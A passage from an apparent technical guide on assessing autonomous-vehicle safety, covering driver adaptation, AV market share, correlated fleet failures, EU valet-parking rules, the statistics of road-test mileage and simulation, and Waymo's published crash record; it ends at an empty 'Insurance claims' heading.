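AVs could also improve the driving around them. In one of the field experiments summarised by Chung and colleagues, nine drivers followed an AV, and the results pointed to smoother traffic and a lower risk of crashes. The drivers needn't have become more careful for this to happen, because people brake less often when the car ahead drives smoothly. *A multi-class non-local macroscopic model with time delay* (2025), a mathematical study of mixed traffic, attributes smoother flow entirely to the AVs, which look far ahead and react almost instantly.

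*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) found a similar effect in a driving simulator. With more automated trucks on the road, the share of following time that drivers spent less than one second behind another vehicle fell from 13.9% to 7.7%. Their habits had not changed, but they spent more time behind trucks, which they followed less closely than cars. They kept gaps under 1.5 seconds for 28.3% of the time they followed cars and 13.2% of the time they followed trucks.

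These figures imply that a driver who spends 20% of the time behind trucks would follow at short gaps about 25% of the time, compared with about 19% for a driver who spends 60% of the time behind trucks. Replacing human-driven cars with automated cars would not produce this reduction, because drivers would have no extra trucks to follow. A safety case shouldn't rely on AVs improving other drivers' behavior.

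Because the evidence is mixed, developers should repeat their violation tests with different assumptions about how people adapt to AVs. For example, they could make cut-in gaps 2 m shorter or double the number of people who step out. If the AV meets its target only when people behave as they did before, the developer needs evidence of how people behave where the AV will operate.

### What a larger share of AVs changes

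It is tempting to think that lawful-traffic tests will become realistic as AVs replace human drivers. Suppose a share `s` of vehicles is automated and always lawful, and the remaining drivers keep their habits. The rate of violation encounters with vehicles then falls by `s`. Pedestrians and cyclists still break rules as often as before, so the total is:

`encounters per mile = (1 − s) × encounters with vehicles + encounters with pedestrians and cyclists`

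In the next table, the AV starts with one violation encounter with a vehicle every 500 miles and one with a pedestrian or cyclist every 2,000 miles. Both rates are illustrative.

| Share of AVs | One encounter with a vehicle per | One encounter of any kind per |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 miles | 400 miles |
| 20% | 625 miles | 476 miles |
| 50% | 1,000 miles | 667 miles |
| 90% | 5,000 miles | 1,429 miles |
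| 100% | None | 2,000 miles |

Encounters with human-driven vehicles would fall tenfold only if 90% of vehicles were automated. No share of AVs can reduce total encounters tenfold, because pedestrians and cyclists remain. The relevant share is that of AVs in the surrounding traffic, which may be much higher in a city centre than across the country.

Even this modest benefit assumes that drivers' habits stay fixed. If one vehicle in five is automated and the remaining drivers break rules around AVs 25% more often, the rate stays at its original level (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The benefit also depends on who gives up driving. If robotaxis mainly replace trips by drunk drivers, the rate could fall by more than `s`, but if careful drivers switch first, it will fall by less.

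An AV's own skill usually affects its crash rate far more than the share of AVs in traffic does. Of the two AVs compared earlier, the better one crashed once per 5 million miles among human drivers and the worse one once per 50,000. If half of all vehicles become automated, the worse one still crashes once per 100,000 miles.

### Identical vehicles with identical faults

AVs do not always obey the rules either. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that Waymos illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, and continued to do so after a software update. A fault in shared software can appear in every city where the fleet operates, whereas a human driver who makes this mistake usually affects one vehicle. A correct update can also fix every vehicle at once, which isn't possible with human drivers.

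Average crash rates don't show the risk of many AVs failing at once. Suppose a city has 1,000 AVs, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in the road on any day. If the failures are independent, about one AV stops each day. If they all have the same cause, all 1,000 stop together about once every three years, and none stop on other days. The average number of failures is the same, but in the second case ambulances may be unable to get through.

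Something similar seems to have happened in Wuhan in April 2026. According to Understanding AI, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across the city, including on freeways, and several crashes appear to have resulted. Developers should therefore test what happens when many AVs lose the same map, network connection or remote-assistance service at once.

AVs can also get in each other's way. Two may meet at a narrow gap and each wait for the other to go first. Millard-Ball describes the opposite problem, in which AVs cut in front of one another because each expects the other to brake. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between Cruise robotaxis in 2023.

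Lawful-traffic tests are well suited to finding gridlock among AVs, since AVs can block a junction even when everyone obeys the rules. Developers can fill a simulated district with copies of the same AV and look for places where they get stuck. They should also include different software versions and other companies' AVs, because two copies of one system may cooperate only because they make the same predictions.

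### Dedicated lanes, ports and mines

A developer could also try to make the lawful-traffic assumption true by keeping rule-breakers out of the ODD, but a dedicated lane does this only partly if other traffic can cross it. In Peachtree Corners, Georgia, a May Mobility shuttle was travelling in an AV-only lane when a driver in the next lane turned right across it. The shuttle hit the car, and at least one person went to hospital, according to Understanding AI. The driver was supposed to yield to the AV lane, but nothing physically prevented the turn.

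A barrier between junctions would prevent most cut-ins, but the AV would still meet crossing traffic at every gap. A proof that assumes nobody enters the lane is therefore unreliable if even one entrance is poorly protected. Closing the gaps, or building bridges over them, would make the lane much safer but also much more expensive.

Ports and mines have an advantage because the operator can decide who enters, train those people and ban anyone who breaks the rules. The site may still have visiting lorry drivers, maintenance crews and people on foot. Staff can also become careless, especially if the AVs always stop for them. An operator who records only collisions would miss this carelessness, because a worker might take the same shortcut in front of an AV a hundred times before getting hurt.

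### Parking facilities under the EU's 2026 rules

The EU does not assume lawful traffic even in car parks, where vehicles move slowly. Its rules for automated valet parking entered into force on 24 March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving. They limit the AV to 30 km/h and require the manufacturer to set a lower maximum where the layout makes one necessary.

They are also stricter about collisions than the rules for streets. The European Commission requires the AV to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or are already in its path in the direction of travel. This applies however short the time to collision is and however fast a pedestrian is walking.

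Low speed makes this requirement realistic. With a delay of 0.25 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², an AV needs 7.9 m to stop from 30 km/h, but only 1.3 m from 10 km/h. If a child could step out from between parked cars 2 m ahead, the AV would have to drive no faster than about 13 km/h. The collision rule can therefore limit the AV's speed more than the official maximum does.

The prescribed tests include both lawful and dangerous behaviour:

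- Another vehicle claims its right of way, and the AV has to yield.
- An object crosses the AV's path with a high risk of collision, both in full view and after being hidden.
- An object moves towards the AV against the direction of travel.
- The wireless connection, a sensor or the car park's own equipment fails.

Manufacturers select the tests that are relevant to the ODD, and the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can ask for more tests. An assessor should check that a manufacturer has not dropped the crossing tests on the grounds that pedestrians aren't allowed in the car park. Someone may still walk in through the vehicle entrance to look for a lost phone.

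### When a restriction justifies relying on lawful tests

A site can allow more encounters with traffic violations if tests show that the AV handles them well. Suppose an authority will accept one crash per million miles caused by violations. Without violation tests, it has to assume that every encounter ends in a crash, so the site can have no more than one encounter per million miles. If reliable tests show that the AV crashes in at most 1 of every 100 encounters, the site can have one encounter per 10,000 miles. A modest set of violation tests can therefore cost less than a near-perfect fence.

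The operator also has to prove that encounters are rare. Twenty AVs that each drive 10,000 miles a year would take five years to cover a million miles. Cameras at the gates and crossings can provide evidence sooner by counting people who enter without permission before any AV arrives. The operator should keep counting once the AVs arrive, in case people behave differently around them.

The restriction has to work for the AV too. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. A driver trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI. Nobody hit the Waymo, but an AV that leaves its ODD can create a danger that none of its approved tests covered.

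Before accepting lawful tests as the main evidence for a restricted site, an assessor should ask for:

- barriers that can physically stop a vehicle or pedestrian, with extra protection at every entrance and crossing;
- sensors that detect an intruder and stop nearby AVs, with test results for both;
- a geofence, which is a virtual boundary that keeps the AV inside the site, and a safe place to stop before reaching it;
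- a log of every breach, including harmless ones, and a breach rate above which driverless operation stops;
- a procedure for reassessing the site when its layout or use changes.

The EU already requires the last of these for valet parking. For example, if a week of building work opened a hole in the fence and brought in contractors who had never seen an AV, the operator would have to suspend driverless operation or show that the AV can cope with these changes.

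## Decide how much road testing can be removed

Unlike a port, a city's streets can't be fenced off to keep out most rule-breakers. A developer who wants to replace road tests on those streets with simulations has to know how much the road tests would have proved, and how much of that can be proved by other evidence.

### What crash-free miles prove

Suppose an AV crashes `λ` times per mile on average, and every mile carries the same risk. The chance that it drives `n` miles without a crash is `(1 − λ)ⁿ`, which is very close to `e^(−λn)` when `λ` is small. After `n` crash-free miles, the developer can rule out any crash rate that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The limit is where:

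`e^(−λn) = 0.05`, so `λn = ln 20 ≈ 3` and `λ ≈ 3/n`

Under the 3/n rule, an AV that has driven n miles without a crash has, with 95% confidence, a crash rate of at most 3/n per mile. After a million crash-free miles, the limit is three crashes per million miles. Lowering it to one per million takes three million crash-free miles. A single crash raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation in *Driving to safety*, using 2013 figures for US traffic. They found that an AV would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The other distances in the table follow from the same formula.

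| Event | Rate for human drivers, per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

The last two distances look achievable, but an AV would have to be extremely safe to complete them without an incident. One that crashes half as often as human drivers would complete the 1.6 million miles without a reported crash only 22% of the time.

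Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for AVs that do fail. Showing that an AV with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers is safer takes about 5 billion miles, and the test would still succeed only half the time. Estimating a fatality rate like that of human drivers to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 AVs, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion.

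Wachenfeld and Winner reached a similar result for Germany in the same year. They calculated that an AV would have to drive 6.62 billion km to prove, at the 5% significance level, that it is about twice as good as human-driven vehicles. Wang and colleagues, who cite this figure, add that the distance would grow if the AV were compared only with competent and careful drivers. These calculations use old crash statistics, but the distances would still be unmanageable with newer ones.

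The amount of road testing an AV needs depends heavily on the fatality rate it is compared with. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the UK. By the 3/n rule, an AV would need about 220 million death-free miles to match the US rate and 580 million to match the UK rate. Even within Pennsylvania, the fatality rate on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. An assessor should therefore agree the comparison with the developer before the test begins. DGITM (2022), a French government transport directorate, analysed the national accident database to set such reference rates, with separate figures for urban public transport outside the Paris region.

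The EU's indicative target for fully automated vehicles is 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take 3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours without a death, or about 34 years of continuous driving by 100 AVs. At an average of 25 mph, the target is about 2.7 times as strict as the US fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly because nothing limits the fleet to 100 vehicles. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that a fleet of that size would already have permission to operate. Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can prove beforehand. Strigini compares the problem to certifying an airliner. Most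 large airliners turn out to have low accident rates, but before a new type carries passengers, the regulator has to decide whether it will be one of the exceptions.

The 3/n rule holds only for the conditions in which the AV drove. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components, notes that failure rates can depend on the environment, so one overall rate may mislead. Crash-free miles in a simulator where every driver stops at red lights therefore give no upper limit for the crash rate in a city where some drivers run them.

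### How earlier evidence reduces the miles

The 3/n rule doesn't use anything the developer knew before the road test, so an AV that has passed thousands of violation tests needs as many miles as one that has passed none. Bayesian inference can take the earlier tests into account through a prior, which gives the probability of each possible crash rate before the road test. The assessor then updates the prior with the road test results. With this method, "95% confidence" means a 95% probability that the crash rate is below the limit. Under the 3/n rule, it means only that an AV above the limit would probably have crashed during the test.

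The prior is hard to choose because nobody can justify a probability for every possible crash rate. If the road test has no crashes, an arbitrary prior can decide the result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes one limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the fatality rate is below this goal". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

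If the AV has no failures, that prior has a simple form. Let `p` be the highest acceptable rate, `ε` the developer's stricter goal, and `θ` the confidence that the AV meets the goal. In the worst case, an AV that meets the goal only just does so, with a rate of exactly `ε`. An AV that misses the goal has a rate just above `p`, which is unacceptable but takes the longest to reveal itself. After `n` miles without a failure:

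`confidence = θ·(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ·(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)·(1 − p)ⁿ]`

Zhao and colleagues applied this formula to the limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with a goal 100 times stricter. The 50% row uses the same formula.

| Confidence before the road test that the AV meets the goal | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
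| 3/n rule, ignoring earlier evidence | 275 million |

Strong earlier evidence reduces the required miles by three-quarters, but weak evidence makes the test longer than it would be under the 3/n rule. At 95% prior confidence the formula requires no miles, so a developer can avoid the road test by overstating `θ`. The assessor should therefore examine `θ` more closely than any other number in the calculation.

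Zhao and colleagues suggest basing confidence in an AV's safety before road testing on what proportion of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults. Failure-free simulation can then raise that confidence. But few driverless systems have a long enough record for the initial estimate, and 90% confidence that a new AV is 100 times safer than a human driver would be very hard to defend. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that the method could make road testing feasible only if confidence is already fairly high.

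Even with that much confidence, testing against the EU's fatality target would take a test fleet too long. With `θ` at 90% and a goal 100 times stricter than the target, the 30 million hours fall to about 7.5 million, which is still more than eight years of continuous driving for 100 AVs. Before launch, developers can realistically use road miles to test claims about crashes, but not about deaths.

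The method also requires a lot of driving once an AV has failed. After one death, a developer with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a conventional Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand.

An assessor also can't reuse the worst-case prior to answer a different question, such as how many deaths to expect. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that each prediction has its own worst case. Zhao and colleagues found that reusing the prior from another question makes the answer too optimistic.

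### A worked example with lawful traffic and violations

Suppose an authority's limit is one crash per million miles. An AV is safe enough only if it is sound in both lawful traffic and violation encounters. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that an AV that is sound in both never crashes, that an AV with a flaw in either crashes once per million miles, and that soundness in one is independent of soundness in the other. The developer wants 95% confidence that the AV is sound in both.

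1. Multiply the two prior confidences. With 50% in each, `θ = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25`, so there is a 75% chance of at least one flaw.
2. Calculate how likely a crash-free run of `n` miles is. A sound AV always completes it, and a flawed one does so with probability `e^(−n/1,000,000)`.
3. Combine the two: `confidence = θ / [θ + (1 − θ)·e^(−n/1,000,000)]`.
4. Set the confidence to 0.95 and solve for the distance: `n = 1,000,000 × ln[19·(1 − θ)/θ]`. The 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05.

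With `θ = 0.25`, the logarithm is ln 57, or 4.04, so the AV needs 4.04 million crash-free miles. The last column shows the values without the assumption of independence, for the least favourable combination of the same two confidences.

| Confidence in lawful traffic | Confidence in violation encounters | Confidence in both, if independent | Crash-free miles needed | Without assuming independence |
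|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 4.04 million | No distance is enough |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 3.15 million | 3.35 million |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 2.94 million | 2.94 million |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 1.49 million | 1.56 million |

Raising confidence from 50% to 90% that the AV never crashes in lawful traffic removes 22% of the road-test miles. Proving it would remove only 27%, because the doubt about violations remains. Raising confidence to 90% for both lawful traffic and violations removes 63%.

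Evidence about lawful encounters saves more road testing when the developer also has good evidence about violations. Raising confidence in lawful encounters from 50% to 90% saves 1.65 million miles if confidence in violation encounters is already 90%, but 0.9 million if that confidence is 50%. A developer with a strong proof of safety in lawful traffic and no violation tests should therefore spend the next part of the budget on violation tests.

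The remaining miles have to include violations at their normal rate, so miles on a closed site don't count towards the total.

### What happens if the assumptions change

The first row of the table shows how much the independence assumption can matter. With 50% confidence in each area, the AV could still be certain to be sound in one and flawed in the other, in which case no crash-free run could show that it is sound in both. With 90% confidence in each, the assumption matters much less, because the probability that the AV is sound in both must be at least 80%.

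The crash rate of a flawed AV matters even more. Suppose the flaw in lawful traffic still causes one crash per million miles, but the flaw in violation encounters causes only one per 10 million. The authority wants to rule out the second flaw anyway, because its crashes are head-on collisions with wrong-way drivers. Starting from 50% confidence in each, the AV now needs 29.4 million crash-free miles. Raising lawful confidence to 90% barely shortens the test, since any flaw in lawful traffic would show up long before the test ended. Raising violation confidence to 90% instead cuts the distance to about 7.6 million miles.

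The shorter road test in the first example therefore depends on the two flaws being equally easy to discover. If violation flaws are rarer but deadlier, as the earlier figures on wrong-way driving suggest, lawful evidence may not shorten the road test at all.

A sound AV may also crash occasionally. If it crashes once per 10 million miles, the mileage in the first row rises from 4.04 to 4.49 million, and the AV has a 36% chance of crashing over that distance. The developer needs a rule, agreed in advance, for how to treat such a crash. Without one, the developer will be tempted to call it bad luck and leave it out.

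### Software updates and new cities

A developer who replaces the prediction software would like to count the old version's miles as evidence that the new version is safe. Zhao and colleagues calculated when that is reasonable. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has some confidence that the new one is no worse.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles needed |
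|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs far more miles than the 69 million that were enough for the old one, because the assessor had strong evidence for the old design but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. If the developer can show directly that the new version meets the original goal, assessing it from scratch may be better.

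Lawful tests can support part of the claim that a new version is no worse than the previous one. If an update changes only how the AV parks, a rerun of the lawful suite and an analysis showing that the emergency braking code is unchanged might justify very high confidence in that claim. The developer also has to rerun the violation tests if the update changes how the AV predicts cross traffic.

The EU regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, requires a manufacturer to change the software's identification if an update alters a unit's function in a way that matters for approval. The manufacturer must also notify the authority of changes to sensors, which are then subject to further assessment. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that every software version needs some road testing, because reliability can fall from one version to the next even if it rises over the long term.

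The same calculation applies when an AV moves to another city. If an AV has driven where few people speed, its developer can't be 99% confident that it will be as safe where most people do. The developer should measure local violations before claiming that the old miles count.

### The dispute over mileage and simulation

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars", which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, argues that validation by mileage is infeasible, so models and proofs must provide most of the evidence. Its arithmetic is right, and Kalra and Paddock also concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". But the failure of one method doesn't make another sufficient. In the worked example, a flawless proof about lawful traffic still left 2.94 million of the 4.04 million miles to drive.

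The safety engineer Philip Koopman and others counter that a simulation can't reveal hazards nobody knew about, because it contains only what its builders put in. Koopman and Widen give examples such as an overloaded mobile network or a power cut that disables traffic signals. Machine-learning systems can be brittle in such novel situations. Developers can simulate a power cut, but only if they think of it first.

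Some simulation researchers reject this. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that looks for unknown unsafe events by letting many simulated road users interact freely. In about 6,000 test runs, the planning software of Autoware, an open-source autopilot, crashed roughly once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* goes further towards realism by adjusting how often simulated drivers make each type of error until the mix of crashes matches official statistics. The adjustment assumes that doubling how often an error occurs doubles the crashes it causes, which may not hold if drivers compensate for one another's mistakes.

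These simulators can find combinations that no engineer wrote down, such as a speeding car that hides a cyclist from a turning AV. They are much less likely to find an element that nobody built into the simulation. The Autoware test gave the planner perfect information about signals and surrounding objects, so it could not have revealed a sensor that mistakes a reflection for a green light. Koopman's objection is therefore strongest for perception and for infrastructure failures, and weaker for the behaviour of other drivers, which developers can measure and vary.

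Regulators and operators mostly combine the methods, as Waymo does and as the UN's GTR 26 requires, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This is the most defensible approach, but requiring all the methods does not specify how much of each is enough. Two developers could both comply even if one drove 10,000 road miles and the other drove 10 million.

Staged deployment can help the authority decide how much road testing to remove. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work by Bishop and others in which a conservative calculation of future failure-free operation determines how far a fleet may expand. With 90% confidence in each area, the AV from the worked example has a 19% chance of a flaw. If the authority first allows 100,000 miles, the chance of a crash is about 1.8%. If it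 first allows 10 million miles, that chance is 19%, and a flawed fleet would crash about ten times before anyone reviewed the results. After 1.49 million crash-free miles, the chance of a flaw falls to 5%, and the authority can allow a larger fleet.

### Which road tests lawful evidence can replace

Developers drive on public roads to estimate crash rates, find situations they didn't expect and check the simulator. Evidence from tests that assume lawful traffic helps with each purpose to a different extent, so a developer who asks to halve road testing should state which purposes the cut affects.

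When estimating crash rates, evidence from lawful-traffic tests can replace some road miles by raising prior confidence, as in the worked example. Simulations can also make estimates from the remaining road data more precise. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how close an AV came to other vehicles in 138 real junction scenes and in simulations of the same scenes, then added 781 further simulations. Their estimate of the average distance was as precise as one from 807 real scenes.

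The method uses the simulator's results to cancel out chance variation in the real ones. With plenty of simulations, the share of real samples it can save approaches the square of the correlation between simulated and real results. In the junction scenes the correlation was 0.995. A correlation of 0.5 would save at most 25%. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07 and the saving was negligible.

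If a simulator replaces every real red-light runner with a driver who stops, the correlation will be poor in the scenes that matter most. Luo and colleagues also estimated only averages, which they warn may not capture safety-critical concerns. For example, an AV could keep a comfortable average distance and still hit one car in every 10,000 encounters.

Road logs have to record what kind of mistake the AV made. Salako and Muhammad describe a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed hazards. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how many were missed hazards. They found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. For violation encounters, the log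 should also record what the other road user did, so the assessor can separate the two parts of the crash rate.

Lawful simulation is least able to replace road testing meant to find surprises. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither scenario tests nor random road miles are always better at finding faults. Suppose, for example, that a fault appears in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary driving situations. A road test with 10,000 situations would miss it 90% of the time.

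Suppose the developer instead runs 10,000 scenario tests, 100 in each of 100 groups, and the fault appears in 1 of every 50 tests in one group. The tests would have only a 13% chance of missing it. But if the fault appears only when somebody breaks a traffic rule, and all 100 groups assume lawful traffic, the tests would miss it every time.

Scenario tests can also direct effort towards faults that rarely cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", which would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of those improves safety less than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years. Random road driving tends to find the frequent faults first.

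Finding the rest takes a long time. If there are 50 unknown hazards and the AV meets each one once per million miles, a road test of 300,000 miles will reveal about 13 and leave 37. After three million miles, two or three will probably remain. A developer should plot how many new kinds of event appear in each 100,000 miles. If the number is still high, the AV isn't ready for shorter road tests, even if it scores well in simulation.

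Lawful road data are useful but incomplete for checking the simulator. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper, testers observe near-misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios and 45 of 2,000 comparable simulations. They want 95% confidence that the two near-miss rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but they reach only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91%. The simulator passes only after the testers improve it and it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs.

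This overall comparison, like an average realism score, can hide errors in the few scenarios that contain violations. The testers should repeat the comparison for each type of violation and use track tests where road data are too scarce. Zhao and colleagues point out that when failures are very rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, so an inaccurate simulator that also produces none will appear to match it.

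Once a simulator has passed validation for ordinary driving, the developer can reduce cost and risk by no longer driving many routine miles, such as repeated lane keeping or stops at red lights after each update. Tests with lawful traffic can also save road miles by finding basic faults before the AV reaches the road.

### A decision table for assessors

The percentages in the table come from the worked example, so an assessor should recalculate them with the developer's own figures.

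| What the developer presents | Road testing the assessor can let the developer drop | What the assessor should still require |
|---|---|---|
| The AV fails reliable lawful tests | None | A fix and a repeat of the tests before any driverless road use |
| A proof or lawful tests only, for open roads | Routine miles that a checked simulator can reproduce; at most 27% of the miles for estimating crash rates, and possibly none | Violation tests, and road driving to find surprises |
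| Lawful and violation tests, but no comparison of simulated violations with real ones | As above | Track tests of each main violation, with the simulator's predictions recorded beforehand |
| Lawful and violation tests in a simulator checked for both | A large share of the miles for estimating crash rates, up to 63% | Road driving until new kinds of event become rare, then a small first fleet |
| A restricted site with a proven low rate of breaches | Most testing on roads outside the site | Driving on the site itself, and a log of every breach |
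| An update that demonstrably leaves prediction, planning and emergency braking unchanged | Most of the miles already driven by the old version | A rerun of both test suites and a short road check |
| An update to prediction, or a move to a city with different driving habits | Only miles whose results don't depend on the change | New violation tests with local data, and fresh road miles |
| A claim before launch that the AV meets a fatality target | None on the strength of the claim, since no test fleet can confirm it | The evidence behind the prior confidence, limits on fleet size, and dates for reviewing the results |

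## Compare the approval with crash data from the road

Before launch, a developer can only estimate how often an AV will meet someone breaking the rules and how often it will crash when that happens. Once a fleet carries passengers, an assessor can check both estimates against its records. A simple crash count isn't enough for this because it combines crashes the AV causes with those other people cause, so the assessor has to separate the two before comparing them with the safety case.

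### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo published. The intervals are calculated from those counts and assume that the human crash rate is exact.

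| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault. It takes the human figures from police reports in the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where it drives most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human figures to account for the 32% that nobody reports to the police.

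The results by crash type are more useful for judging how the AV copes with violations:

| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

In a typical junction crash, one driver makes a mistake and the other has to respond, so human drivers are the responder in about half of their 404 crashes. An AV that never made the mistake but responded no better than a human would still have had about 202 crashes. Waymo had 15, which is 93% fewer even if other drivers caused all of them, so its AVs seem to avoid most junction crashes that other drivers start. Part of the difference could come from Waymo's choice of routes, since an AV that avoids difficult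 turns encounters fewer mistakes by other drivers.

The same calculation gives a much less favourable result for rear-end crashes. Human drivers would be in the vehicle in front in about 85 of their 169 rear-end crashes, and Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes in total. If nearly all of those 88 were other vehicles hitting a Waymo, then Waymos get hit from behind about as often as human drivers do.

Waymo also had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against 13 expected, but the difference is not statistically significant. Many head-on crashes begin when someone drifts across the centre line, the violation that leaves an AV the least time to find a new safe path. An assessor should therefore not use the overall 82% as evidence that the AV copes well with oncoming drivers.

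### Fatal crashes

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. In the study by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have had about six over the distance Waymo has driven.

At least two fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* describes a January 2025 crash in San Francisco as the first fatal one involving a truly driverless vehicle. According to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit a Waymo from behind in September 2025 as it turned into a parking lot, landed in front of another car and later died in hospital.

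If those were the only two fatal crashes, Waymo's rate would be 67% below the human rate, but the 95% interval would run from 96% lower to 21% higher. At the same rate of fatal crashes, Waymo would need roughly 410 million miles for the whole interval to fall below the human rate. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) reports that the fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, so it could reach that total during 2027.

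It would still cover only surface streets. Waymo excludes freeways from these figures because it has driven few miles on them, so the record provides no evidence about wrong-way drivers on divided highways. Researchers at the company have prepared for a later comparison by calculating separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025, *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*).

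### An independent count of crashes

Teoh and colleagues used their own method instead of Waymo's. They read the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the vehicle had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it. If no two of the three researchers agreed on the answer, all three discussed the case. They counted "maybe" as "yes", which counts more crashes against the AV.

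Waymo had 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Austin had two crashes, too few to draw a conclusion. Waymo was in three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected, but the true rate could be from 62% lower to 269% higher than that of human drivers.

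The researchers also judged whether the AV was the "primary contributor" to each crash, and answered yes or maybe for 10 of Waymo's 64. We can use these figures to roughly divide the crash rate into crashes the AV causes and crashes other people cause. If one driver is the main contributor to each crash, the numbers of vehicles involved imply that human drivers are the main contributor to about 54% of their crashes.

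| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This driver mainly contributed | 2.18 | 0.20 | 91% | 83–96% |
| Somebody else mainly contributed | 1.88 | 1.08 | 42% | 25–57% |

Waymo caused 91% fewer crashes than human drivers did, but it was in only 42% fewer crashes that other people caused. An AV can achieve most of the 91% reduction by driving lawfully and attentively itself, which tests in lawful traffic can measure. The 42% figure is a better check on a claim about how an AV handles other people's violations, though it also includes crashes caused by mistakes that broke no law.

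The advantage appears larger than 42% in Waymo's junction figures, but those figures cover only injury crashes, include crashes from 2025 and 2026, and use a different human benchmark. To know which figure applies to the current software, an assessor needs the analysis behind the 42% figure repeated for recent crashes.

### Insurance claims

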